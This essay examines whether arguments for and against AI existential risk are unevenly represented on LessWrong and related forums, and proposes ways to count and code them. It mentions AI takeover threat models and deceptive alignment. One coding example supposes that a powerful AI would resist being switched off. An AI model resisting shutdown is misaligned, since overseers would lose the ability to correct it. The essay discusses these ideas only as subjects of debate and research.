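The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) put the risk at about 10%, and in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* he explained why estimates such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy. One of his main reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

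He quotes a casual discussion among members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, in which one forecaster compares the debate to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christian belief by argument. Many more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting its defenders. So whether or not Christianity is true, a fair-minded person who looks into the question will find that believers have an answer to every common objection, and that their opponents often haven't heard the answers.

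The forecaster thinks AI risk is similar. Someone who hears the case and puts the chance below one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years as a dissident in a field she considers silly. This matters more if the people who lose interest are well informed, such as neuroscientists who think the relevant abilities are far out of reach, or engineers who find progress in machine learning slow. If asked for their reasons on the spot, they would probably give weak arguments that the other side can answer, but their case might be much stronger after years of work.

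A participant in the same discussion recalls that it took him a while to understand Aquinas's five proofs of God and then to see why they fail. A complicated argument can last a long time because few people who doubt it want to do that work.

The forecasters accept that the comparison doesn't show the worry about AI is mistaken. Defenders of evolution also built a large archive of prepared answers to creationists, and they were right. The forecasters relied on general experience, not on a survey of people who had looked at the case for AI risk and then disengaged. Their account explains how an argument pool could become lopsided without anyone being dishonest, but it doesn't show how lopsided this one is.

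### One newcomer against a prepared community

According to Sempere, some people who are very worried about AI have noticed that each newcomer has her own reasons for rejecting their view, and that they can convince her only by discussing those reasons one-on-one. He thinks this gives a misleading picture of the balance of arguments, because each newcomer brings a few objections to a conversation with people who know all the community's arguments, and nobody collects the newcomers' objections.

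Suppose the community has 20 risk arguments, and each of 20 newcomers has thought of two objections that nobody else has. The newcomers have 40 objections between them, but each conversation includes only two. If the arguments are all independent and each shifts the log-odds by 0.1, a newcomer who puts the risk at 5% after counting her own two objections will move to about 28% after accepting the community's arguments. Accepting the other 38 objections as well would bring her down to just under 1%. She never hears them, because the other newcomers either changed their minds or left without writing anything down.

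This example assumes that the newcomers' objections are different and sound. Twenty people who give twenty different reasons may be improvising, and each reason may have a good answer. In that case, someone with a correct view would have to convince people one at a time. The remark that Sempere paraphrases fits both possibilities, so it is weak evidence for his conclusion.

### The reply about effort

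In a long reply in the comments, Rob Bensinger wrote that he thought selection of this kind was real but minor. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He joined in 2013 and helps communicate its research and strategy, according to MIRI's *Rob Bensinger* page.

He suggested that people may well have put more effort into arguments against AI risk than into arguments for it, but that the effort was shallower. People look for different objections when they want to win an argument at the office or write a newspaper column than when they work on the question full time. In saying this, he partly conceded Sempere's point, since the forecasters were worried about the lack of sustained work by sceptics.

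Bensinger also argued that extra effort matters less because the debate is old. Even if one side works ten times as hard, the difference is smaller when people are looking for their thousandth argument than when they are looking for their tenth. A simple model supports him. Suppose each side has the same number of arguments to find, and an hour of work is equally likely to turn up any of them. When the harder-working side has found 63% of its arguments, the other has found about 10%, so the first has more than six times as many. After both sides have done ten times as much work, the first has found practically all of its arguments and the second has found 63%, so the ratio has fallen to about 1.6 to 1.

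But the model assumes that shallow work and deep work turn up the same arguments. If sceptics mostly spend an hour each on the question, they will keep finding the same easy objections, and ten thousand such hours may not produce an argument that takes one person a month to work out. So Bensinger's point about shallow effort weakens his point about diminishing returns. New AI systems also provide evidence that nobody could have cited ten years ago, so both sides have new arguments to find.

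He added that members of these communities look for flaws in their own arguments more than religious apologists do, though this is only an impression. One LessWrong writer, by contrast, has complained that the "market" for criticism there seems inefficient, because many critics specialize in a single kind of flaw and authors rarely respond much.

Finally, Bensinger argued that because of pressures outside the forums, intellectual circles probably produce more arguments against AI risk than for it. Machine-learning researchers have an interest in saying that their work is safe, and they far outnumber the people who study AI catastrophe. Academics have trouble publishing on the subject in leading journals, so they tend to ignore it. Journalists gain from sensational stories on either side. MIRI began with the aim of building advanced AI quickly, and he said its first big donor, Peter Thiel,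 withdrew his support after deciding that the institute had become too gloomy.

He and Sempere may both be right, because they are counting arguments in different places. Persuasive-arguments theory concerns the arguments a person hears. If a machine-learning professor dismisses AI risk over lunch, LessWrong readers won't see the professor's reasons unless somebody posts them on the forum.

Sempere replied that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid people to argue that MIRI was wrong. Bensinger then pointed to his published list of 18 reasons not to be extremely pessimistic, two of them redacted. Another commenter objected that this was a single post against MIRI's much larger body of writing about the danger. Bensinger answered that such a standard would make it impossible to take anyone's high estimate seriously. Readers suspect a writer who gives mostly risk arguments of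 hiding the rest, but if she gives equal numbers on both sides, they conclude that she can't really be so worried. Sempere said that he did not suspect deceit and that the problem could lie with the community as a whole, just as medieval scholars accumulated proofs of God without conspiring.

### Getting an argument onto the page

At the end of his post, Sempere predicted that the community could easily put a few weeks of combined work into arguing against a document that had taken him a few days. The comments partly confirmed this. Bensinger's opening reply continued into a second comment, and the discussion went on for thousands of words. Most of the discussion was thoughtful, and some commenters agreed with Sempere. But an author who expects to answer that many objections, on a subject he regards as a distraction from other work, has a reason not to publish.

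Some people inside the community have written up the sceptical case. Ben Garfinkel (2018) argued for "measured skepticism" in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. The movement published the transcript on its own site, so at least one sceptic had a prominent platform well before the contests described below.

Scattered criticism is easier to overlook. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel took questions from EA Forum members, one of whom disputed a slide from an earlier talk and said that the LessWrong community had noticed many important problems with the classic arguments. If so, the counterarguments were already in the pool, but a researcher who had studied the subject closely could still think they weren't. A newcomer is even less likely to find objections that exist only in old comment threads.

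Worries about misuse can reduce the number of published arguments for AI risk. Someone may believe AI could soon become very dangerous because they have worked out a specific way to build it, and publishing that argument could help others do so. Nick Beckstead, who announced the larger of the two contests, asked entrants not to publish very concrete proposals for building advanced AI, and ruled out prizes for any essay whose publication would do more harm than good. The published posts don't show how many risk arguments have gone unwritten for this reason.

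Workshops and private conversations spread arguments without leaving much of a record. Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran reasoning workshops. After leaving, the co-founder alleged that the workshops were partly intended to make people afraid of AI. Bensinger found the allegation believable but said he had heard conflicting accounts, and that neither of the two workshops he attended had seemed dishonest. Sempere had been involved with a related camp and warned that his experience might not generalize.

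### Paying for critiques

Prize money can persuade people to write up arguments they would otherwise keep to themselves. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. Beckstead wrote that others had not examined the fund's assumptions closely enough, and that a mistake could misdirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He also wanted to test the claim that experts could easily explain what was wrong with the speculation about AI but couldn't be bothered to, which is much like the forecasters' comparison.

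The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the rules described roughly as AI that could replace human workers in any job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Future Fund's estimate | Wins $500,000 for moving it to | Wins $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
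| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

These terms were slightly more favorable to counterarguments than they look. To win $500,000, an entrant had to lower the first estimate by 8 percentage points or raise it by 20, which are distances of 0.85 and 1.12 in log-odds. For the $1.5 million prizes, the log-odds distances are 1.74 and 2.83. If arguments are independent and each shifts the log-odds by 0.2, winning one of these larger prizes would take nine counterarguments or fifteen risk arguments.

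The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the claims and the same amount for a standard critique of its position. Beckstead listed five earlier works or series that would have qualified as references, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He also listed three critiques that might have qualified, including one by Garfinkel.

Entrants had reason to wonder whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem could judge fairly. Beckstead acknowledged this and promised that a panel of forecasters with strong records, chosen by an outside company, could award extra prizes for entries the fund had wrongly passed over. But the fund didn't plan to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to decide which ones deserved attention, which favours authors who already have an audience in the community.

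The contest ended before its deadline of 23 December. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023), another large funder of work on AI safety, then ran a smaller contest with six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. It hoped the contest would encourage people who had started essays for the Future Fund to make them public. Some of their arguments might otherwise have gone unpublished after FTX collapsed.

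Open Philanthropy gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts. An essay could win by changing beliefs in either direction. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so a good argument for either side could surprise some of them.

Both first prizes went to essays on the sceptical side, so a funder that took AI risk seriously had paid for some of the more careful arguments against it. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its training. One of the second prizes went to *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

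Earlier in 2022, another contest on the forums offered $20,000 for short arguments in favour of AI safety. Judging by the sums, funders seem to have been at least as willing to pay for criticism as for persuasion. But a prize supports long projects less well than a salary does. Someone can write a contest essay in a few weeks, while the forecasters thought that a strong sceptical case might take years.

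### What readers promote

Sceptical contest entries can also do well with voters. On the Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page, the entry with the highest karma, at 91 points, is *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by Katja Grace, who also led the 2024 survey of AI researchers. She argues, among other things, that advanced AI might not pursue goals single-mindedly, that slightly wrong values might not lead to disaster, and that greater intelligence might bring less power than people assume. The second entry, with 75 points, is Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, in which he is pessimistic about defence. The third, with 56, is an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that AI won't take over the world by out-planning people.

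Voters on a forum built around concern about AI gave the most karma to a list of objections, which counts against the idea that members simply bury views they dislike. But Grace was a respected researcher within the community, and Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard. Their scores don't show how voters would treat an equally good objection from someone with no reputation and an unfamiliar vocabulary. Finding out would require comparing posts of similar quality, which is part of what makes the balance of arguments on a forum hard to measure.

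### What happens when people repeat an argument

When a disputed argument is repeated, people can come to accept it as fact. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated AI risk by dividing it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, a method that tends to give lower estimates. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that the method is biased. Sempere wrote that people around him expected him to treat Soares's post as having settled the matter. He would rather have given some weight to both the post and Carlsmith's method.

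Bensinger agreed with Soares's argument but thought "debunked" was too strong a word. A reader who heard only that someone had refuted the method would probably lower her estimate of its value far more than a reader who saw the argument itself. Sempere's account of the pressure, though, is an impression of his own social circle, and a different circle might have repeated Carlsmith's conclusion just as uncritically.

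Descriptions of an opinion as unusual can spread in the same way. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* gives an AI safety researcher's reasons for thinking there is about a 90% chance that AI turns out safe by default, which adds several counterarguments to the pool. But a commenter pointed out that the post also described 90% as unusually high for people in the field, without giving evidence. If readers repeat that description, he warned, others may conclude that the well-regarded people are all very worried and that they should be too. This would be an information cascade, in which people copy a belief because others seem to hold it. The remark could therefore make readers more worried, even though the post's arguments favour optimism.

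### New arguments in 2025 and 2026

Both sides have produced many more arguments since Sempere wrote. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They had been making most of its arguments online for years, so few would have been new to long-standing members of LessWrong.

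The replies may have been newer to those members. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, posted a critical review on X that more than 100,000 people viewed. He objected that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use large numbers of AI systems to help make later ones safe. He also thought that a poorly designed ban could backfire by giving slower developers time to catch up. Other critics complained that the book offers no theory that data could refute. Its defenders replied that an argument about future systems can be sound even if nobody can test it yet.

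Bensinger's reply to MacAskill on LessWrong shows how a counterargument can change as it circulates. Bensinger took MacAskill to be fairly relaxed about the danger and broadly content with the AI companies. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that this was a serious misreading. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, found that alarmingly high, and thought the companies reckless. In the exchange, which Bensinger later published, Shlegeris says that people at MIRI often make this mistake, hearing "this argument overlooks a consideration" and taking it to mean "everything will be fine because of my plan".

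The altered version of an argument is easier to refute than the original, so a forum can end up with many replies to the altered version and few to the original. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident and linked to the correction at the top of his post. He also maintained that MacAskill's review had misrepresented MIRI in about a dozen ways, and that few people seemed interested in correcting those errors. Either side's arguments can be lost this way, and the published record of one dispute doesn't show which side loses more of them.

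On the sceptical side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. They expect people to stay in control of AI through ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and security. The AI Futures Project, which had forecast a much faster transformation, published a reply that July. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that adoption will be so slow and that AI progress faces such firm limits.

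Narayanan and Kapoor have worked on their case for years, and they have university posts and a large readership. It is therefore harder to claim that nobody does sustained work on the other side than it was in early 2023. But they publish mainly outside the forums, and members who read only the replies will know the essay's conclusion and supposed weaknesses better than its reasons.

The risk side has also reached larger audiences. In March 2026 Bensinger recommended a new documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, to LessWrong readers and reported that MIRI staff generally ranked it with the book.

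### Cheap writing

Language models have greatly reduced the time it takes to turn an idea into an essay. This could help sceptics more than believers, because the forecasters' explanation depends on the time required. People who think the subject is silly won't spend a month on it, but they might spend twenty minutes. Alternatively, worried members may use the same tools to answer every objection within the hour. Models may also mostly restate well-known arguments, which would lengthen the archive without adding new arguments to the pool.

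*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which the site's moderators published in March 2025, required authors who use a model to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A 2,000-word post therefore takes at least 40 minutes, far less than the days that Sempere spent. The moderators were stricter with newcomers, whose posts they review before publication. This is a sensible defence against spam, but it most affects outsiders, who are probably more sceptical on average than established members.

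Models also affect how people read arguments. The EA Forum's staff have posted automatically generated summaries under some posts, and a busy reader may read only the summary. Shlegeris used models to check a summary. He gave them MacAskill's review and Bensinger's account of it, and their responses described the account as inaccurate and unfair. He suggested that Bensinger run the same check before publishing in future. The check takes a minute or two and could preserve counterarguments that most members would otherwise see only in their opponents' words.

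## How to measure the balance of arguments on a forum

Nobody appears to have published a count of the arguments for and against high AI risk on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, though one may exist that is hard to find. Researchers have analysed text from these forums for other purposes, and one team has counted the arguments on each side of the AI risk debate, but those arguments came from a podcast.

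### What researchers have counted

*From Paperclips to Bombs* comes closest to measuring the balance of arguments on a forum. It classifies 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "Abstract" posts discuss future dangers such as an uncontrollable superintelligence, and "tangible" posts discuss the misuse of existing systems. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before the release to 39.5% after it. But the classifier compared each post with sample sentences, one of which describes nanobots turning everything on Earth into paperclips. A post arguing that nanobots couldn't do this would probably have counted as abstract too, so the results don't show whether posts argued for or against AI risk.

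*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) grouped texts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and academic preprints into five clusters by topic. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) analysed far more text, 25,841 LessWrong posts and 708,807 replies, and sorted the arguments into six forms, including deduction, probability and personal experience. People can use any of these forms to argue for either side.

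The count by side comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral, so 55% of those that took a side were pessimistic.

The models then grouped lines of reasoning that relied on the same causal mechanism, such as "AI was designed rather than evolved, so it has no drive to dominate". The table shows the results for two of the questions that divided the guests.

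| Question | Optimistic side | Pessimistic side |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI become decisively powerful? | 21 lines of reasoning, 8 mechanisms | 35 lines of reasoning, 5 mechanisms |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control of it? | 29 lines of reasoning, 12 mechanisms | 35 lines of reasoning, 8 mechanisms |
| Both | 50 lines of reasoning, 20 mechanisms | 70 lines of reasoning, 13 mechanisms |

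On these two questions, pessimists supplied 58% of the lines of reasoning but only 39% of the distinct mechanisms. The whole debate on existential risk contained 70 mechanisms, apparently 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic. So the podcast leans toward pessimism if one counts lines of reasoning and toward optimism if one counts mechanisms, and the same could easily be true of a forum.

### Which posts and comments to include

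*From Paperclips to Bombs* uses posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment". The researchers collected about 14 comments per post but classified only the posts. Leaving out comments could greatly affect a count of arguments on each side, because much of the disagreement on a forum takes place in replies. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because sceptics object in the comments under worried posts, but worried members also object under sceptical ones, as Sempere found.

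Sampling posts by tag can also determine in advance what balance a study finds. The EA Forum's *AI skepticism* page collects posts skeptical of the case for AI risk, so a sample taken from it would consist almost entirely of counterarguments. The page is useful for finding counterarguments but not for estimating how common they are. Hand-picked texts have the same problem. *AI discourse analyzed* used AI to extract the main disagreements from a hand-picked set, which can show what people disagree about but not how common each side's arguments are.

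Researchers can estimate the balance of arguments from a random sample of posts and comments about AI. If coders find that 70 of 100 randomly chosen arguments favour high risk, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 400 arguments, it falls to about 4.5. The real margin will be wider if coders take several arguments from each post, because arguments by one author tend to favour the same side. Researchers who combine data from several forums should remove cross-posts.

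### What counts as one argument

Counting posts is easy but misleading. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* and Grace's list of counterarguments each contain many arguments but would each count as one post.

Counting every premise, on the other hand, gives too many arguments. Koçak and colleagues found that a typical line of reasoning on the podcast had five premises. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. His premises include the claims that permanent safety would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that nobody has ever maintained complex software without bugs indefinitely. Neither claim supports his conclusion much by itself. Pessimistic conclusions also had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, so counting premises would make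 the podcast look more pessimistic just because pessimists explained themselves at greater length.

A workable rule is to count a reason as one argument if accepting it alone would change a person's risk estimate. Under this rule, Yampolskiy's two premises about bugs count as one argument.

### Coding the side

Coders first need a specific question, such as the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, because the same argument can fall on different sides of different questions. The claim that even a hostile AI would leave some people alive is a reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction, but not that humans will permanently lose control. On the podcast, the roboticist Sergey Levine concluded that current AI is risky because people misuse it and it is not reliable enough, not because it is too capable. Koçak and colleagues' models coded this as optimistic about existential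 risk and pessimistic about the reliability of AI systems.

Coders should also classify each argument by its content, regardless of who wrote it. For example, Bensinger works for an institute known for its pessimism, but his list of reasons not to be extremely pessimistic contains counterarguments.

The table shows how coders might treat some invented passages if the question is extinction by 2100.

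| Passage | Code |
|---|---|
| "A powerful AI would resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal otherwise." | Risk argument |
| "AI can't improve very fast, because new data centres take years to build." | Counterargument |
| "AI may never have long-term goals, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off." | Counterargument that rebuts the first passage |
| "Companies will give AI long-term goals because such systems are more useful." | Risk argument that rebuts the third passage |
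| "Climate change deserves the money more." | Neither, because it concerns priorities |
| "Since AI could kill everyone, here is a way to monitor it." | Assumes high risk without arguing for it |

Many familiar objections to working on AI safety are not counterarguments in this sense. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, has thirteen entries. Five would clearly lower someone's estimate of the risk of extinction, including the claims that AI will be safe by default and that nobody would deploy a dangerous system. Six are about something else, such as whether the field already has enough people, and one of those assumes the danger is so great that the work is hopeless. Two are hard to classify. A coder who counted all thirteen as sceptical arguments would make the pool look much more balanced than it is.

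### Rebuttals and unstated assumptions

Coders should record which argument each rebuttal answers. Suppose a forum has ten risk arguments, each with one rebuttal, and each rebuttal has one reply. A plain count gives twenty items on the risk side and ten on the other, but the ten replies only defend the original risk arguments against the rebuttals. Recording the links lets a researcher report the ten original arguments separately and see which ones still have unanswered objections.

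The links also show when several disagreements depend on another. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and identified seven points of conflict. Four of these depended on a fifth, which was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If the two men settled that, the other four would probably disappear.

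Posts that take high risk for granted are harder to classify. Many technical posts on the Alignment Forum propose a way to make AI safer but include at most a sentence on why anyone should worry. Such a post gives the reader no new argument, but it could still influence her through social comparison, so these posts need to be counted separately.

Researchers have differed on whether to code unstated content. Koçak and colleagues filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on, and 76% of the conclusions needed at least one. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a survey discussed below, coders used only what people had explicitly written, so they would not treat "AI is nothing to worry about" as a claim that AI won't cause extinction. Coding only explicit statements is safer for a forum, because coders who fill in premises will attribute arguments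 to authors who never made them, and will probably find it easiest to add the arguments they already know.

### Merging duplicates

Two statements make the same argument if one objection would defeat both. By this test, the claims that AI will resist shutdown, acquire money and hide its intentions can count as one argument, because the objection that AI won't have long-term goals would defeat all three. But a reader who accepts that AI will have such goals might still doubt that it could hide its intentions, which is a reason to count the claims separately. No single level of detail is correct, so researchers should group the arguments once into narrow categories and once into broad ones, and report both results.

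Using different levels of detail on the two sides would distort the count. The podcast catalogue lists three pessimistic mechanisms separately, though they look quite similar: technology outpacing human control, self-improving AI escaping human control, and AI progress outpacing safety work. Merging them would reduce the pessimistic side from five mechanisms to three on the question of speed. On the other side, *List of arguments against working on AI safety* has a separate entry for doubts that human-level AI is possible, but also calls them a special case of the view that AI is safe by default. Two people, ideally one from each side of the debate, should merge the same statements independently to catch uneven merging.

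The number of distinct arguments also depends on how many statements coders read. A standard estimate of the chance that the next statement will contain a new argument is the share of statements so far whose argument has appeared only once. On the podcast's two questions, 10 of the 50 optimistic lines of reasoning (20%) relied on a mechanism that appeared nowhere else, compared with 3 of the 70 pessimistic ones (4%). More interviews would therefore probably add more new mechanisms to the optimistic side than to the pessimistic side. If a forum's counterarguments are similarly varied, a small sample will miss more of them than of the risk arguments.

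### Four measures and an example

Once coders have listed the statements and the distinct arguments behind them, they can measure argument asymmetry in four ways. Each measure is a percentage of arguments on the risk side.

1. *Share of statements:* every time somebody makes an argument, it counts once.
2. *Share of distinct arguments:* each argument counts once, however many people repeat it.
3. *Share weighted by readership:* each statement counts once for every person who reads it.
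4. *Share among new arguments:* only the distinct arguments that a given reader has not considered count.

Suppose coders find 100 statements on a forum, 70 of risk arguments and 30 of counterarguments. After merging duplicates, they have 20 distinct risk arguments and 15 counterarguments. Each statement of a risk argument has 300 readers on average, and each statement of a counterargument has 500, perhaps because disagreement attracts attention. One long-standing member already knows 15 of the 20 risk arguments and 5 of the 15 counterarguments.

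| Measure | Risk side | Other side | Share favouring high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Distinct arguments | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| Weighted by readership | 70 × 300 = 21,000 | 30 × 500 = 15,000 | 58% |
| New to this member | 20 − 15 = 5 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 33% |

The forum looks heavily one-sided by the first measure but only mildly so by the second and third. Two-thirds of what this member has yet to learn favours lower risk. For a newcomer who knew none of the arguments, 57% of what she had to learn would favour high risk.

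Persuasive-arguments theory is mainly about new arguments, so the fourth measure fits it best. It is also the hardest to obtain, because a researcher has to ask people what they already know. The researcher could show members the list of distinct arguments and have them mark the ones they had considered before. People may claim to recognize arguments they have never seen, so the researcher could also ask them to explain a few in their own words. Averaging the results separately for newcomers and veterans would show how many of the forum's arguments are still new to each group.

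The share of statements is the easiest measure to calculate and probably the closest to members' general impressions, so it may be what people mean when they complain that a forum is one-sided. But it is a poor measure of the reasons available there, because one popular argument can account for dozens of statements.

### Karma as a stand-in for readers

Forum administrators could count how many people open each page, but outsiders usually have to rely on karma and comments, which are imperfect measures of readership. A post with 60 ordinary upvotes and 50 ordinary downvotes scores only 10 points, though at least 110 people saw it. If counterarguments attract more downvotes, weighting by karma will underestimate how many people read them. Established members' votes also count for more, which distorts the score further.

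Comment counts can rank posts differently from karma. On the EA Forum's page of sceptical posts, *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* has 216 points and 16 comments. *Two contrasting models of "intelligence" and future growth* has 74 points and 32 comments. If we estimate readership from karma, the first had about three times as many readers as the second, but if we use comments, it had half as many. The number of people who voted would be a better guide than either, though most readers never vote. Researchers who don't have page views should calculate the weighted share with several of these measures and see whether the result changes much.

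Even page views would miss some readers and count people who left after the first paragraph. An argument near the end of a long post has fewer readers than the post does, and a comment may have far fewer.

### Rating strength

All four measures treat strong and weak arguments alike. To correct for this, judges can rate the strength of each distinct argument, and researchers can add up the ratings instead of counting the arguments. If the 20 risk arguments in the example had an average weight of 0.2 in log-odds and the 15 counterarguments averaged 0.3, the totals would be 4.0 and 4.5, and the risk side's share would fall from 57% to 47%.

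The result depends on who the judges are. Suppose worried judges give the average risk argument 4 out of 5 and the average counterargument 2, and sceptical judges do the reverse. With five judges of each kind, the average is 3 for both sides. With eight worried judges and two sceptics, it is 3.6 for risk arguments and 2.4 for counterarguments, though nobody has changed their opinion of any argument. Averaging hides the main disagreement, so researchers should report the two groups' ratings separately. The most informative ratings are probably those that go against a judge's own view, such as a sceptic's opinion of which risk arguments are strongest. Judges shouldn't see who wrote an argument or how much karma it received.

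Members of the public can't easily replace such a panel. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed Americans ten arguments for AI risk and a control. They presented the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it third most compelling, and every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Either many participants didn't read closely or they were rating something other than how well the arguments supported the conclusion. A rating study of forum arguments should include a similar control so that researchers can tell when the ratings mean little.

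### Checking the coders

Different people will code some passages differently, so at least two should work independently on the same sample. The simplest check is how often they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For *From Paperclips to Bombs*, three people classified each of 40 posts. Pairs of them agreed 80.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.615, which implies that they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. This is moderately good agreement. The coders found that many of the posts mixed the two kinds of risk.

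Correcting for chance agreement matters more when most of the arguments in a pool are on one side. If two coders each label 90% of passages as risk arguments at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Actual agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17. On a one-sided forum, coders can therefore have a high rate of agreement overall but rarely agree about which passages are counterarguments.

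Language models make it practical to code a whole forum, provided that people check a sample. The classifier in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an older and simpler kind of program, matched the human coders' final judgement on 85% of 40 posts. With so few posts, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. Koçak and colleagues used two language models separately and a third to combine their results. Two doctoral students then extracted the reasoning from 30 summaries themselves before looking at the models' version, which helped them notice omissions. They accepted 196 of 200 lines of reasoning without reservation. In an earlier round, before the researchers revised their instructions to the models, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109. The students were checking whether the models had extracted the reasoning correctly, but a count of arguments by side also requires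 checking whether sides were coded and duplicates merged correctly.

Overall accuracy is not enough, because mistakes may favour one side. Suppose 70% of a forum's arguments are risk arguments, and a model codes 95% of these correctly but mistakes 25% of the counterarguments for risk arguments. It is right 89% of the time, yet it reports a share of 74%. If a human check gives the two error rates, researchers can correct the result:

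**true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)**

Here *s* is the proportion of risk arguments that the model codes correctly, and *f* is the proportion of counterarguments that it miscodes as risk arguments. In the example, (0.74 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) gives 0.70. The human sample should include passages where the model found no argument, since it may miss objections that use unfamiliar vocabulary. The sample should also include enough counterarguments to estimate *f* well. On a lopsided forum, this may mean deliberately choosing extra ones.

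### Lists of arguments and sceptics' own reasons

Published lists can show coders which arguments to look for. The EA Forum's *AI safety* page recommends readings on the arguments for risk, including Carlsmith's report and Yudkowsky's list, and has a section of arguments against AI safety. But the risk side has no agreed list. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who are critics of the AI safety community, complained in November 2025 that the community has no standard argument to answer. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest to one. A list based only on that book would leave out the arguments of people who worry about AI risk but reject the book's reasoning.

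Who compiles a list also affects how strong its arguments look. *List of arguments against working on AI safety* was compiled by someone who considers all but one of its thirteen arguments totally weak, and it may summarize them less persuasively than a believer would. Where possible, coders should use lists by people who accept the arguments, such as Barnett's list of ideas that make him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists. They should also keep adding arguments they find in the sample. The number of entries on a list is weak evidence of asymmetry, because it depends on how finely the compiler chose to divide the arguments and when to stop.

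Surveys can reveal objections that forum members seldom make. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a response could fall under more than one.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Is it a counterargument about extinction? |
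|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | No |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Often a bare assertion |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Depends on the date |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | Yes |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Usually not |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5% | Yes |

Few of the people who disagreed gave a reason to think extinction unlikely. The wording compared AI with other dangers, which probably encouraged them to talk about priorities. Their stated reasons also may not be what led them to disagree. The researchers didn't code the comments of people who agreed, so the survey can't show the balance between the sides. It is more useful for checking a forum's list of arguments for gaps. If the list doesn't include the claim that humans will always control AI because they program it, the forum's members may have stopped discussing an objection that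 some outsiders still find convincing.

### What to compare the result with

An even split of arguments is not automatically neutral, so a share of 70% isn't necessarily one-sided just because it is above 50%. If half of the arguments on a geography forum were for a flat Earth, the forum would badly misrepresent the evidence. An even split also doesn't correspond to a risk estimate of 50%, because arguments differ in strength and people start from different estimates.

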